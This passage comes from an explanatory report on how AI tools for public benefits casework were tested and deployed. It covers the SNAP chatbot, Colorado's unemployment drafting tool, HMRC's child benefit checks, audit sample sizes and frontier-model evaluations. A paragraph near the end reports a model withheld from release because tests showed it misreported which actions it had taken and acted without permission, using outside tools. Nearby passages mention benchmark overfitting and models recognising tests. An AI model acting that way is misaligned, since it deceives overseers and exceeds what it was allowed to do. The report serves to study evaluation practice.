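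Use also varied between sites, and was higher at organisations that took in clients quickly than at those that managed cases over a long period. The heaviest users worked where staff had participated actively in training and the organisation kept encouraging them to use the chatbot. Caseworkers who liked it valued getting an answer in seconds while a client was waiting and being able to see the answer's sources.

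The experiment could not have predicted this pattern, because its participants saw a suggestion with every question. A caseworker in the pilot had to remember the chatbot and decide to ask it. A caseworker who skips it when confident avoids some of the harm that wrong suggestions did on easy questions, but the chatbot can't correct her confident mistakes. Low use also limits the total benefit. If a caseworker answers 50 questions a week and asks the chatbot about one, even a 45-point gain on that question would raise her overall accuracy by less than one point.

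Caseworkers' opinions were mixed. The chatbot's Net Promoter Score, the percentage of users who would recommend it minus the percentage who were clearly unenthusiastic, was 11. The first group was 40%, which implies that the second was about 29%. Some results suggested that the chatbot made programme rules easier to learn and the work less stressful, but they were not statistically significant, the sample was small and few people answered the final survey. *Helping the Helpers*, Digital Government Hub's short library entry about the full report, nevertheless states that the tool reduced the effort of learning.

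### A trial with unemployment insurance staff

Colorado tested a language-model tool that drafted questions instead of answering them. When a worker and a former employer disagree about why a job ended, an adjudicator must ask one or both of them for more information before deciding whether the worker qualifies for unemployment benefits. The exchange can take weeks. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes their work with Colorado's labour department and the US Department of Labor on a tool to speed this up. The tool suggests topics to follow up, the adjudicator selects some or adds instructions, and the tool drafts questions for the adjudicator to edit.

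Eight adjudicators tried the tool on 200 past claims from people who had quit their jobs. Each adjudicator alternated between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, in random order. The researchers assigned each claim to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without, and collected 788 drafts. Nobody sent the drafts to claimants, so the trial did not test whether the questions led to better or faster decisions on benefits.

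Six reviewers from the department's quality assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing where each came from. The pairs also included unedited drafts from the model and the questions the department had originally sent. The *p*-value in the table is the chance of seeing a preference at least this strong if the reviewers had no real preference.

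| Comparison | Result | Pairs | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone vs original questions | 54% preferred the model, 31% the original | 90 | 0.1 |
| Unaided trial staff vs original questions | 56% preferred trial staff, 26% the original | 105 | 0.001 |
| Trial staff with the model vs without | No clear preference | 750 | 0.37 |
| Trial staff with the model vs model alone | Strong preference for staff with the model | 202 | under 0.001 |

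Magesh and colleagues write that the model "significantly outperformed" the historical baseline, but their *p*-value of 0.1 is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result is better described as a tendency.

With the tool, adjudicators finished a draft only four seconds faster on average, which could easily be chance. They sometimes dealt with simple claims more quickly, but on complex ones editing used up the time they had saved. They also asked slightly more questions when they followed up, 4.3 instead of 3.8 on average.

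All eight adjudicators still called the tool somewhat or very useful, and six said they would use it regularly, although only half thought it saved them time. A department that relied on a satisfaction survey could have adopted the tool without learning that it had brought no measurable improvement.

### Why the choice of baseline mattered

The Colorado tool looked like a success compared with the department's past work, but not compared with unaided colleagues in the same trial. Magesh and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The department had not chosen the eight adjudicators at random, and they may have been more skilled than the people who wrote the original questions. They also worked without a backlog and saw all the information about a claim in one place. Finally, people may take more care when they know they are in a study (the Hawthorne effect).

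Unaided staff in the trial beat the original questions, but each explanation predicts this, so the result can't distinguish between them. Comparing the eight adjudicators' unaided work in the trial with their own earlier questions would help, because it would hold skill roughly constant. The trial did not allow this comparison because the researchers excluded every claim that any of the eight had originally handled.

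A department that compared the new drafts only with its old ones would have credited the model with an improvement that people achieved without it. The historical comparison is still useful for checking whether the model's drafts are better than what the department has been sending. But to learn what the tool adds, a department must compare staff with and without it at the same time and under the same conditions, ideally those of an ordinary working day.

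Magesh and colleagues argue that the model would probably improve quality in practice, particularly when a surge in claims forces an agency to hire inexperienced staff. This is plausible because unaided staff under pressure may well write worse questions than they did in the trial. But staff who use the model may also have less time to edit its drafts, and reviewers clearly preferred edited drafts to unedited ones. The trial did not test either effect.

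Weaker writers may have gained more. Two adjudicators said the tool often helped them find topics they would have missed. Reviewers had preferred other adjudicators' unaided drafts to theirs, but this gap disappeared when the two used the model. The researchers think this suggests the tool could make decisions more consistent and help less experienced staff. However, they grouped adjudicators by their answers to the post-trial survey, not by experience, and two people are too few to support a general conclusion.

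The SNAP experiment also had a problem with its baseline, because caseworkers normally have access to Google and policy manuals, but the researchers asked participants to use neither. A caseworker who could look up the rules would probably have scored above 49%, so adding a chatbot to normal working methods may help less than it did in the experiment.

### Why reliance may have differed in Colorado

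The Colorado adjudicators showed fewer signs of misplaced trust than the SNAP caseworkers. They submitted the model's draft unchanged only 22% of the time and almost never discarded it, and their edits improved it. This may be because the model's output was easier for them to check. An adjudicator can read a draft question and see whether it fits the claim, but a caseworker can't judge an answer about SNAP without knowing the rule or looking it up. The adjudicators were also specialists in their programme. However, we can't tell from how much of a draft they changed whether they overlooked an issue that the model had missed.

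The lack of improvement is weak evidence about today's best models, because the model tested was small and is now old. Claimants' records had to stay on the department's own secure system, so the researchers chose an open model they could run there, Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, and trained it further on 46,000 examples based on the work of experienced adjudicators. It has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable values in a model, which was small even when Meta released it in 2024. A stronger model's output might need less editing, which would save time on complex claims. It might not improve quality, though, if careful, experienced adjudicators leave little room for improvement.

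### What the latest benchmark leaves untested

*Public Benefits Bench*, from the model-evaluation company Vals AI, tests much newer models on SNAP advice. On 12 October 2026, two models from the AI company Anthropic had the highest scores, Claude Opus 5 with 76.9% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.9%.

In the benchmark, one language model plays a client with a question, and the model under test can ask for more details and search the web. A third model then grades the answer against about seven criteria approved by SNAP experts. The score is the share of all criteria met, so Claude Opus 5's 76.9% is not the share of questions it answered correctly. An answer could meet six of seven criteria and still be wrong about whether the client is eligible.

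An answer can also lose marks despite giving sensible advice. In a published example, a former SNAP recipient in Missouri asks how long the unspent benefits on their card will last. According to the experts' notes, Missouri removes benefits 274 days after issuing them, even if the card is still in use. The model could not confirm which rule Missouri used, but it advised the former recipient to assume the stricter one and spend the money in time. Its answer met three of the five criteria.

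The grading model agreed with human experts on 80.6% of the criteria in a trial sample. When it disagreed, it was more often too strict than too lenient, so the published scores may be slightly too low.

Scores also depend on details of the test's design. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62.1% on the archived first version of Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, from June 2026, and 68.1% on the current version. Letting models hold a conversation raised their scores by 7 or 8 points on average in the first version and by about 24 in the current one.

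Choosing a different benchmark can change the result even more. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* tests how accurately models calculate taxes and benefits for 100 households. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol led the September 2026 ranking with 95.0% but scored only 56.6% on the Public Benefits Bench. Calculating an amount is a different skill from finding out a client's situation and explaining what to do next. An agency choosing a chatbot for caseworkers would need to know which of these tasks its staff find difficult.

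The Public Benefits Bench leaves out several parts of real advice work. Its simulated client reports the facts of the case almost perfectly, which real clients may not. The models don't have the internal manuals and local procedures that agency staff use, and Vals AI found that they struggled when an answer depended on such procedures. A disproportionate share of the questions are about California and New York, and few are about immigration. The scoring also doesn't distinguish trivial mistakes from serious ones, so a wrong answer about an office's opening hours can lower the score as much as one about eligibility.

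Speed would matter too. Claude Opus 5 took about 30 minutes per question, far too long for a client to wait in an office. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash took just over three minutes and scored 65.3%.

The benchmark also didn't test caseworkers, either as users of the models or as a baseline. Its scores can't be combined with Gosciak and colleagues' results to forecast how much Claude Opus 5 would improve a caseworker's accuracy, because the share of criteria met is not the share of suggestions that are correct. Vals AI concluded from its June results that general-purpose AI is not yet reliable on SNAP and advised states to steer residents towards trusted sources. That may be good advice, but without human scores on the same questions, nobody can tell how much more accurate those sources would be.

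## Which gaps recur, and which tests would have found them?

Six gaps between testing and use recur in these cases. Agencies could have exposed most of them by checking a few hundred cases, often before the tool affected anyone. But officials can treat a troubling result as a success, as the UK tax authority did before it expanded its checks on child benefit in 2025.

| Gap | Cases that showed it | Cheapest test that would have exposed it |
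|---|---|---|
| Different base rate | Amsterdam | Silent test that counts flags among current applications |
| Proxy label | Allegheny, Rotterdam | Comparison with an outcome that someone outside the agency recorded |
| Selective labels | Allegheny, Amsterdam, Rotterdam | Audit of a random sample of unflagged cases |
| Staff reliance | Allegheny, the Colorado child welfare trials, the SNAP chatbot experiment | Randomised access to the tool |
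| Wrong baseline | Colorado unemployment insurance | Comparison of staff with and without the tool in the same weeks |
| Harsh downstream process | MiDAS, Dutch childcare benefits, UK child benefit | Following about 100 flagged cases through to appeal |

The UK housing benefit tool is missing because the published figures don't show which change lowered its precision. Plain data faults, such as the false zeros in Allegheny's live scores and the forms that MiDAS could not read, also caused harm. A silent test would probably have found those too.

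### Splitting stored cases by household and date

Testing on stored cases is the cheapest option, but it works only if the developer keeps related records in the same set, either training or test. A random split of records doesn't do this, as Allegheny's first test showed. If a household has three records and the developer randomly puts 30% of all records in the test set, a test record from that household has a 91% chance (1 − 0.3²) of having at least one of the other two in the training set.

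The developer should instead give each household an identifier and keep all its records together in either the training set or the test set. Training on cases before a cut-off date and testing on later ones makes the test harder and more realistic. If an outcome takes two years to appear, the training cases must date from at least two years before the cut-off, because nobody working on that date would have known how newer cases ended. The developer must also choose the tool's variables using only the training cases, and rebuild each test file as it stood when staff made the decision.

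Splitting the data by date can conflict with splitting it by family, because families that return year after year appear on both sides of any cutoff date. Dropping them from the test would remove many of the families a child welfare agency knows best. Reporting results separately for new and returning families avoids this problem, though neither split can correct bad labels.

### How many flags to check in a silent test

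Some of the most useful results of a silent test need no investigation. Staff can count the flags within weeks, which would have shown Amsterdam that its cut-off was too low. They can also recalculate a random sample of scores by hand from the original records. If a fault affects 10% of scores, a sample of 50 has only a 0.5% chance of missing it (0.9⁵⁰).

To measure precision, experienced staff should review a random sample of flagged cases mixed with unflagged ones, without knowing which are which. If *p* is the precision and *n* is the number of flags reviewed, the 95% margin of error is about

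1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

The margin is widest when half the flags are right.

| Flags reviewed | Widest margin of error |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±20 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 400 | ±5 points |
| 2,500 | ±2 points |

A hundred reviews are therefore enough to tell a tool with 60% precision from one with 30%, but not from one with 55%. An agency that wants to compare two groups of people needs a separate sample from each. With 100 flags per group, the margin of error for the difference in precision is about 14 points, so a small audit can detect only a large bias.

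### Auditing cases the tool did not flag

To find out what the tool missed, staff must review a random sample of unflagged cases. If they check 300 and find no misses, they can rule out, at the 95% level, a miss rate much above 1%. This is because the chance of finding no misses at a miss rate of *m* is (1 − *m*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *m* is about 1%. A single miss would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

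An error rate of 1% among the people a search doesn't flag can still mean many missed cases. In 2024, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, piloted a search for parents who claimed child benefit after moving abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that the search covered 200,000 claimants and produced 4,262 matches, of whom HMRC found 2,245 ineligible. If HMRC had also audited 300 of the unmatched claimants and found them all eligible, up to 1% of the 195,738 unmatched claimants, or about 1,960 people, could still have been ineligible. The search might then have found only 53% of the ineligible claimants. To lower that upper limit from 1% to 0.1%, HMRC would have needed to audit about 3,000 unmatched claimants and find them all eligible.

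In child welfare, a full audit of unflagged cases would send investigators to families that staff would otherwise have left alone. A panel of experienced workers could read the files instead, but they would miss any danger that nobody had recorded.

### Randomising who sees the tool's output

An agency can learn how staff respond to a tool by randomly choosing which households' cases include its output, as in Grimon and Mills's trial. Staff should follow the same rules for both groups of cases and record whether they looked at the output. Such a trial also provides the right baseline, because staff handle both groups in the same weeks.

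A randomised trial needs many more cases than an audit. For an 80% chance of detecting a change in some outcome from a share *p*₁ to a share *p*₂, each group needs about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

cases. Detecting a fall in wrong decisions from 20% to 15% takes about 900 cases per group, and a fall from 20% to 18% takes about 6,000.

If a trial assigns the tool by household, a worker who sees scores for some families may learn from them and treat other families differently, which makes the tool's effect look smaller. Assigning the tool to some workers and not others avoids this, but decisions by the same worker resemble each other, so each one adds less information. If each worker handles 50 cases and the correlation between those decisions is 0.05, the trial needs about 3.5 times as many cases (1 + 49 × 0.05), or about 3,100 per group instead of 900.

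### Following flagged cases through to appeal

A correct flag can still ruin a family, as the Dutch scandal showed, so an agency also needs to know what happens after a flag. Staff can select 100 flags at random on the day the tool raises them and follow each case until it closes. For each one, they record what the agency asked for, when it stopped any payment, how long the person went without money, and whether the finding was upheld if challenged.

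Counting successful appeals is not enough to measure an agency's errors. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) cites the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw's argument that when appeals are burdensome, they reveal only a small fraction of those errors. Few of the people accused in Michigan appealed, which supports his argument.

Staff should also record why each case ended. Daw and colleagues describe a lawsuit over Missouri's SNAP call centres, which were so congested that nearly half of all denials were for procedural reasons, such as a missed interview. Callers gave up on 32% of calls in the interview queue. A tester who counted those applicants as ineligible would mistake denials caused by an overloaded phone line for evidence that a tool was right. HMRC's results have a similar weakness, because HMRC ended payments to parents who did not reply, and the published count of ineligible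 claimants does not separate them from parents who were shown to have left the country.

### Would AI checks reduce SNAP payment errors?

US states now have a strong reason to try new tools on SNAP. A 2025 law, H.R. 1, will make states pay part of the cost of benefits from October 2027 if their overpayments and underpayments add up to 6% or more of the total. Some states could owe more than a billion dollars a year. States can reduce these errors by having experienced reviewers check cases before payment, but no state has enough reviewers to check every case. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) compared ways of choosing which cases to check in a November 2026 simulation.

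A risk score can pick out cases likely to contain an error, but the reviewer still has to search for it. A language model could instead read the documents in every case and flag specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a payslip. With both, reviewers check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags.

| Assumption | Search guided by risk score | Check of an AI flag |
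|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer examines | A whole category, such as earned income | One possible discrepancy |
| Time | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Chance of correcting a real error | 50% | 80% |

The data on errors are unusually good. Every month, states draw a random sample of households that receive SNAP, and auditors re-interview them and recheck their files, so the labels don't depend on who was already under suspicion. Chohlas-Wood trained the risk model on records from 2022 and 2023 and tested it on 2024. But the public files leave out households that the auditors found ineligible, so most states' error rates look lower in these files than in the official figures.

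The AI flags, by contrast, were simulated, and no language model read a case file. The simulation assumed that AI could detect errors visible in the documents but not, for example, income from a job the applicant never mentioned. It flagged a random 80% of the detectable errors, then added enough false flags to make 80% of all flags correct.

On these assumptions, the combined approach brought error rates below 6% in 26 of the 27 high-error jurisdictions, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. Where both the combined approach and risk scores alone could reach that target, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much reviewer time.

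Much of that advantage comes from the assumptions in the table. For each real error that a reviewer corrects, the flag takes 6.25 minutes (5 ÷ 0.8) and the search takes 20 minutes (10 ÷ 0.5), before counting time spent on cases with no error. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that the assumptions matter and changed many of them one at a time. Each time, the combined approach remained cheaper in most jurisdictions.

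But the time allowed for a search looks too long. The paper cites a state where experienced caseworkers checked both earned and unearned income in under five minutes. The simulation treats these as two categories and allows 20 minutes for both. Halving the time per category cut the cost ratio from seven to 3.5. If halving it again had the same effect, the ratio would be about 1.75, and another unfavourable change, such as doubling the time per flag, could remove AI's advantage. Doubling the time per flag by itself cut the ratio from seven to 4.2. Quick searches might also miss more errors, which would favour AI, but the cited account doesn't show whether they do.

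The simulation also kept the share of correct flags fixed at 80%, although precision fell short of expectations in Amsterdam and the UK housing benefit scheme. If only 40% were correct, reviewers would check twice as many flags for each real error. False flags would also lead reviewers to miss real errors, because in the combined approach they don't search a flagged case for other errors.

The simulation's assumptions about staff are also optimistic. It assumes that a false flag wastes a reviewer's time but never leads to a wrong correction. Caseworkers in the SNAP chatbot experiment often accepted wrong suggestions, though they had no case documents to check them against. Suppose 400 of 1,000 flags are right and reviewers correct 80% of those, fixing 320 errors. If they also accept 10% of the 600 false flags, they create 60 new errors.

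Chohlas-Wood recommends comparing AI flags with human assessments and then running pilots that measure how quickly and accurately reviewers resolve the flags. A state could start with closed cases that its auditors have already examined, which would immediately show whether 80% precision is realistic. After a silent test, it could randomly assign new applications to ordinary processing, review guided by risk scores, or the combined approach, with equal reviewer hours for the last two. Auditors who don't know the assignments would re-examine about 900 decisions from each group, enough to detect a fall in the share of cases with errors from 20% to 15%. A trial that measures errors in dollars would probably need more decisions, because a few large errors can make up most of the total.

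The trial must include rejected applicants, because the official error rate covers only households that receive benefits. A state could lower that rate while wrongly rejecting more people. The state should also measure delays and extra requests for documents, which the simulation leaves out.

### The UK child benefit checks

Unlike SNAP's AI flags, HMRC's child benefit checks had a large pilot on real cases, and HMRC went ahead despite a high rate of wrong flags. HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families and may have no contact with a parent between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. In the pilot, which ran from March to December 2024, the Home Office checked a random sample of claimants against airline records and told HMRC which ones seemed to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks.

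The National Audit Office describes known flaws in these travel records. They included planned journeys, so a parent who cancelled a trip could appear to have left. A parent who flew out and returned by ferry could appear never to have come back. In the pilot, experienced staff therefore first checked HMRC's payroll tax records for a current UK job. If they found none, HMRC stopped the family's payments and asked for proof of residence.

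| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by employment check | 13%, before contact | 22%, after payments stopped |
| Otherwise found eligible | 34% | 37% |
| Found ineligible | 54% | 38% |
| Undecided in April 2026 | 0% | 3% |

The travel records flagged the wrong family in 46% of the pilot's matches. The employment check cleared some of these families before their payments were stopped, so 46% is not the share who wrongly lost payments. HMRC stopped payments to 3,656 families, of whom 1,411 (39%) were eligible.

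HMRC considered this a strong result. It had found 61% of those 3,656 claimants ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit checks. It forecast savings of £14 for every £1 spent, while the government usually expects at least £3. A cross-government board that reviews data sharing recommended a wider rollout, but its remit did not cover how HMRC treated claimants.

The pilot's figures also implied large-scale harm. HMRC expected to find 20,475 ineligible claimants in the first year. At the pilot's rate, it would also stop payments to nearly 13,000 eligible families. In its equality assessment, HMRC expected a "small additional administrational burden" for fewer than 1% of child benefit recipients, but 1% of 6.9 million is 69,000 families.

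The process that families faced was no longer the one HMRC had piloted. At a workshop in May 2025, staff moved the main safeguard, the employment check, to the end of the process because the temporary workers hired for the rollout lacked the experience to do it. For travellers to most European countries, they also replaced a letter of about six pages with one of 14 pages and more than 70 questions. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun that the matches now covered absences over the previous five years, not just 12 months.

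HMRC wrongly caught some parents in Northern Ireland because they had flown out of Belfast and come home through the Republic of Ireland. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling': 63% of parents wrongly targeted* reported that at least 15,000 of the parents whose payments HMRC had stopped were legitimate claimants. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* reported that HMRC's head, John-Paul Marks, acknowledged in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee that the pilot had used payroll data as a cross-check. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025) summarises the reply of 14 November, in which HMRC defended the pilot, admitted service failures in the expansion and promised to give parents a month to provide evidence before stopping payments.

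The share of wrong flags in the rollout depends on when the cases were counted. By the end of December 2025, HMRC had resumed payments in 71% of cases and found just under 5% of claimants ineligible, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). By April 2026, 59% were eligible and 38% ineligible, according to the National Audit Office. Eligible parents could often prove their case within weeks, whereas most findings of ineligibility came in January and February. A resumed payment was also not necessarily a final decision.

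The rise from 46% to 59% probably overstates how much worse the flags became. After the complaints, HMRC let parents confirm their eligibility by phone without documents and used a simpler employment check, and both changes probably cleared some ineligible claimants.

HMRC had a reasonable case for using travel records. The alternative it considered was to ask every family to reconfirm its eligibility, and even the troubled rollout saved an estimated £60 million. The National Audit Office also concludes that the pilot showed the data was valuable. HMRC's decision to stop payments before asking any questions was harder to justify. It could have given every family a month's notice and kept nearly all of the savings, because paying all 9,010 ineligible claimants for four more weeks would have cost about £1 million at 2026–27 rates if each had one child, or £1.6 million if each had two.

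### When to stop

An agency is more likely to act on a bad result if it decides beforehand which results would make it stop. HMRC tracked losses prevented and the share of claimants found ineligible, but had no target for how eligible families fared. Its internal auditors also found that no single senior official was responsible for the scheme.

HMRC could have selected 100 random cases when it opened them, followed them all to a decision, and agreed to pause if 49 or more turned out to be eligible. If the rollout had been as accurate as the pilot, where 39% of stopped payments were to eligible families, this rule would have caused a needless pause about 3% of the time. At the rollout's actual rate of 59%, it would have caused one about 98% of the time. HMRC would have had to wait for all 100 decisions because the cases that closed first were mostly those of eligible families.

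HMRC could also have run a faster check. It opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks and nearly 22,000 after it scaled up in mid-September. A few experienced staff could have run the old employment check on 100 of the early cases. If those cases resembled the rest, about 22 of the parents would have had a current UK job, whereas the pilot's process would have left almost none. HMRC could then have paused while more than 90% of the families still had their payments.

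Repeated checks cause more false alarms. If an agency applied the 49-in-100 rule to ten separate batches, a tool that was performing as expected would have about a 23% chance of triggering at least one pause. The agency can set a stricter limit for each batch, or accept some needless pauses because they do less harm than leaving a harmful tool in use. It should also restart the count whenever it changes the data, the staff or the process.

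HMRC resumed in March 2026 with a cap of 50 new cases a week, which it raised to 100 in late April. A separate team checked the handling of every case, and staff phoned claimants to see whether they understood the new forms. HMRC reinstated the employment check and added ferry and rail records. A new working group decides when to expand, but the National Audit Office reports no numerical limit at which it must stop.

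### What US and EU rules require

The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), also known as M-25-21, requires US federal agencies to test AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. Tools for deciding benefit claims, detecting fraud and setting penalties are presumed to fall into this "high-impact" category. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the memorandum's minimum practices to the previous administration's policy.

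Before deployment, an agency must run tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes and complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment. After deployment, the agency must monitor the tool for harm and for changes in its data or setting, train the staff who use it, and give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact tool that doesn't comply.

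The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum allows large exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Small, short pilots are exempt if that officer certifies them, although the agency must still let people opt in or out where possible and apply the minimum practices where practicable. The memorandum also excludes systems that follow only human-written rules, so it probably would not have covered the logic trees in MiDAS. It governs only federal agencies, while states and counties run most of the American tools discussed here.

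The EU's AI Act will impose similar duties on benefit tools, but a July 2026 amendment moved the start date for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Tools already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. An authority could therefore introduce a benefit tool before the new start date and have until August 2030 to meet the requirements.

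Once the duties apply, providers must test a high-risk system before use against measures and thresholds they set in advance. They must also put it through a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the Act's requirements. Organisations that use the system must monitor how it operates, as the digital rights group Access Now notes in its summary of the Act.

The European Commission's *Essential Services* page lists examples of high-risk tools, including software that flags benefit applications for a human to investigate and a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular application. A tool that only summarises medical reports can be exempt from the high-risk requirements if the case handler must still review the relevant information. The Commission's guidelines on these categories were still a draft in mid-2026, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's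 *Essential Services Spotlight*.

Neither set of rules specifies how many cases to check or how many wrong flags are too many. An agency could comply with both and still make HMRC's mistake of judging a pilot mainly by the money it saved.

### Cost, privacy and the ethics of randomising help

Cost is a weak reason to skip the smaller tests. Reviewing 100 flagged and 300 unflagged cases would cost about £8,600 at the £21.43 that the UK government paid councils for each housing benefit review. Thorough re-investigations cost more, but Amsterdam spent €500,000 on a tool it abandoned, and HMRC had to handle more than 22,500 calls from parents during its first rollout. Randomised trials are harder for a small county to afford, but several counties with the same tool could run one together.

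Privacy is a more serious concern, because testing requires access to sensitive records. For its pilot, HMRC gave the Home Office the names, birth dates, home addresses and national insurance numbers of 200,000 people, about 89 for every claimant it found ineligible. But using more data can also spare people an intrusion. The employment check used records HMRC already held and cleared 527 families before anyone contacted them. In a silent test or audit, an agency can limit access to a few reviewers, delete the output afterwards and bar its use against the people in the sample.

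That last promise is hard to keep in child welfare. A reviewer who finds a child in immediate danger can't ethically ignore the danger, even if acting spoils the test. The agency should decide beforehand which findings require action and count those cases separately. When a benefits audit finds an underpayment or overpayment, the agency can correct it without treating the recipient as a suspect.

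One objection to random audits of unflagged people is that they unfairly burden families who have given no cause for suspicion. But an agency that checks only people it suspects can't learn whether its suspicions are sound. SNAP already imposes this burden by re-interviewing random households every month. The burden is easier to justify if the agency continues payments during the audit and doesn't penalise people for honest mistakes.

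The strongest ethical objection to randomised trials is that they may withhold a useful tool from a child who needs it. This objection matters most when good evidence already shows that the tool helps. Before the Colorado child welfare trial, nobody knew whether showing workers a score would help them protect children or distract them. Giving the score to every worker would also have been an experiment, but without a comparison group. During the trial, workers in both groups could still investigate any child they were worried about. If an agency can't train all its staff at once, it can choose the order by lot without making anyone wait longer than necessary.

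Randomising the help itself is much harder to defend. An agency should not draw lots over whether to visit a child its staff believe is in serious danger, or whether to pay an eligible family. If it has too few investigators for a group of similar, less urgent cases, a lottery may be as fair as any other way of choosing which to investigate.

Consent doesn't fully resolve the problem. People can reasonably opt out of an adviser's chatbot, but if they could decline a fraud check, those committing fraud would be more likely to do so. The agency would then measure precision in a group with unusually little fraud, and the result would not apply to everyone else. For such tools, independent ethical review, public notice and a firm stopping rule are more practical protections than individual consent.

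## Which of these lessons apply to evaluations of frontier models?

Most of the gaps between testing and use in casework have a counterpart in tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes a general "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be afterwards. But the comparison with casework is limited, because some frontier models can recognise a test and some could cause harms too serious to learn about through live use. Testers of dangerous abilities also try to find the most a model could do, which can be far more than it does for an ordinary user.

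### What developers test before release

Developers run three main kinds of test, and each informs a different decision.

| Kind of test | Question | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmark | How well does the model do useful tasks? | Whether it is worth releasing, and for which uses |
| Test for dangerous abilities | How much could it help someone cause serious harm, for example through a cyberattack? | Which safeguards it needs, and whether to release it at all |
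| Behaviour test | Does it deceive people or go beyond its instructions? | Whether people can safely let it act for them, or it needs more training |

Launch announcements usually feature capability scores. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

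In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in tests. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. However, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that it was less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

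A developer that judged the model only by its capability would probably have released it, much as the UK tax authority expanded its child benefit checks after judging the pilot mainly by savings. OpenAI withheld it because it gave more weight to the behaviour test results than to the capability gains. That decision is not evidence that the tests predict behaviour in public use, because an unreleased model has no public record, just as a report that a hotline dismisses has no recorded investigation. If the tests were too strict, OpenAI could learn that only from its own staff's use of the model.

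### Are test tasks like real requests?

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) says that models do better on benchmarks than at real work partly because benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for a particular benchmark. Hong, Burnham and Bye tested models on tasks from their own employer, the research organisation Epoch AI, and held the results to the standard they would apply to a colleague. They tested six models on 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

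The best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 studied many examples and still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, included newer models and again found that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees.

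These results are little help in estimating how much of Epoch's work AI can do, but they are more useful for identifying what models still get wrong. The researchers removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove each task once a model masters it, the remaining tasks will always make models look unready.

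In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks with many steps, completed real requests from its own researchers without anyone stepping in. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

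The average hides large differences between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. A change in the mix of tasks can therefore look like progress. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and checks rose from 20% to 50% of the total, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI's mix did change between March and October, so better agents and better choices about what to delegate could both have contributed to its result.

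Selective labels are a problem here too. Researchers presumably avoid delegating many tasks they expect an agent to fail, so those tasks have no recorded result. OpenAI's 46% covers only the work its researchers chose to delegate, and the rate for all their work could be much lower.

### What a grader can miss

Many coding benchmarks count a task as solved if the model's code passes automatic tests. Passing is a proxy for what a software project needs, which is code its maintainers will accept. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written code that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected about half of it.

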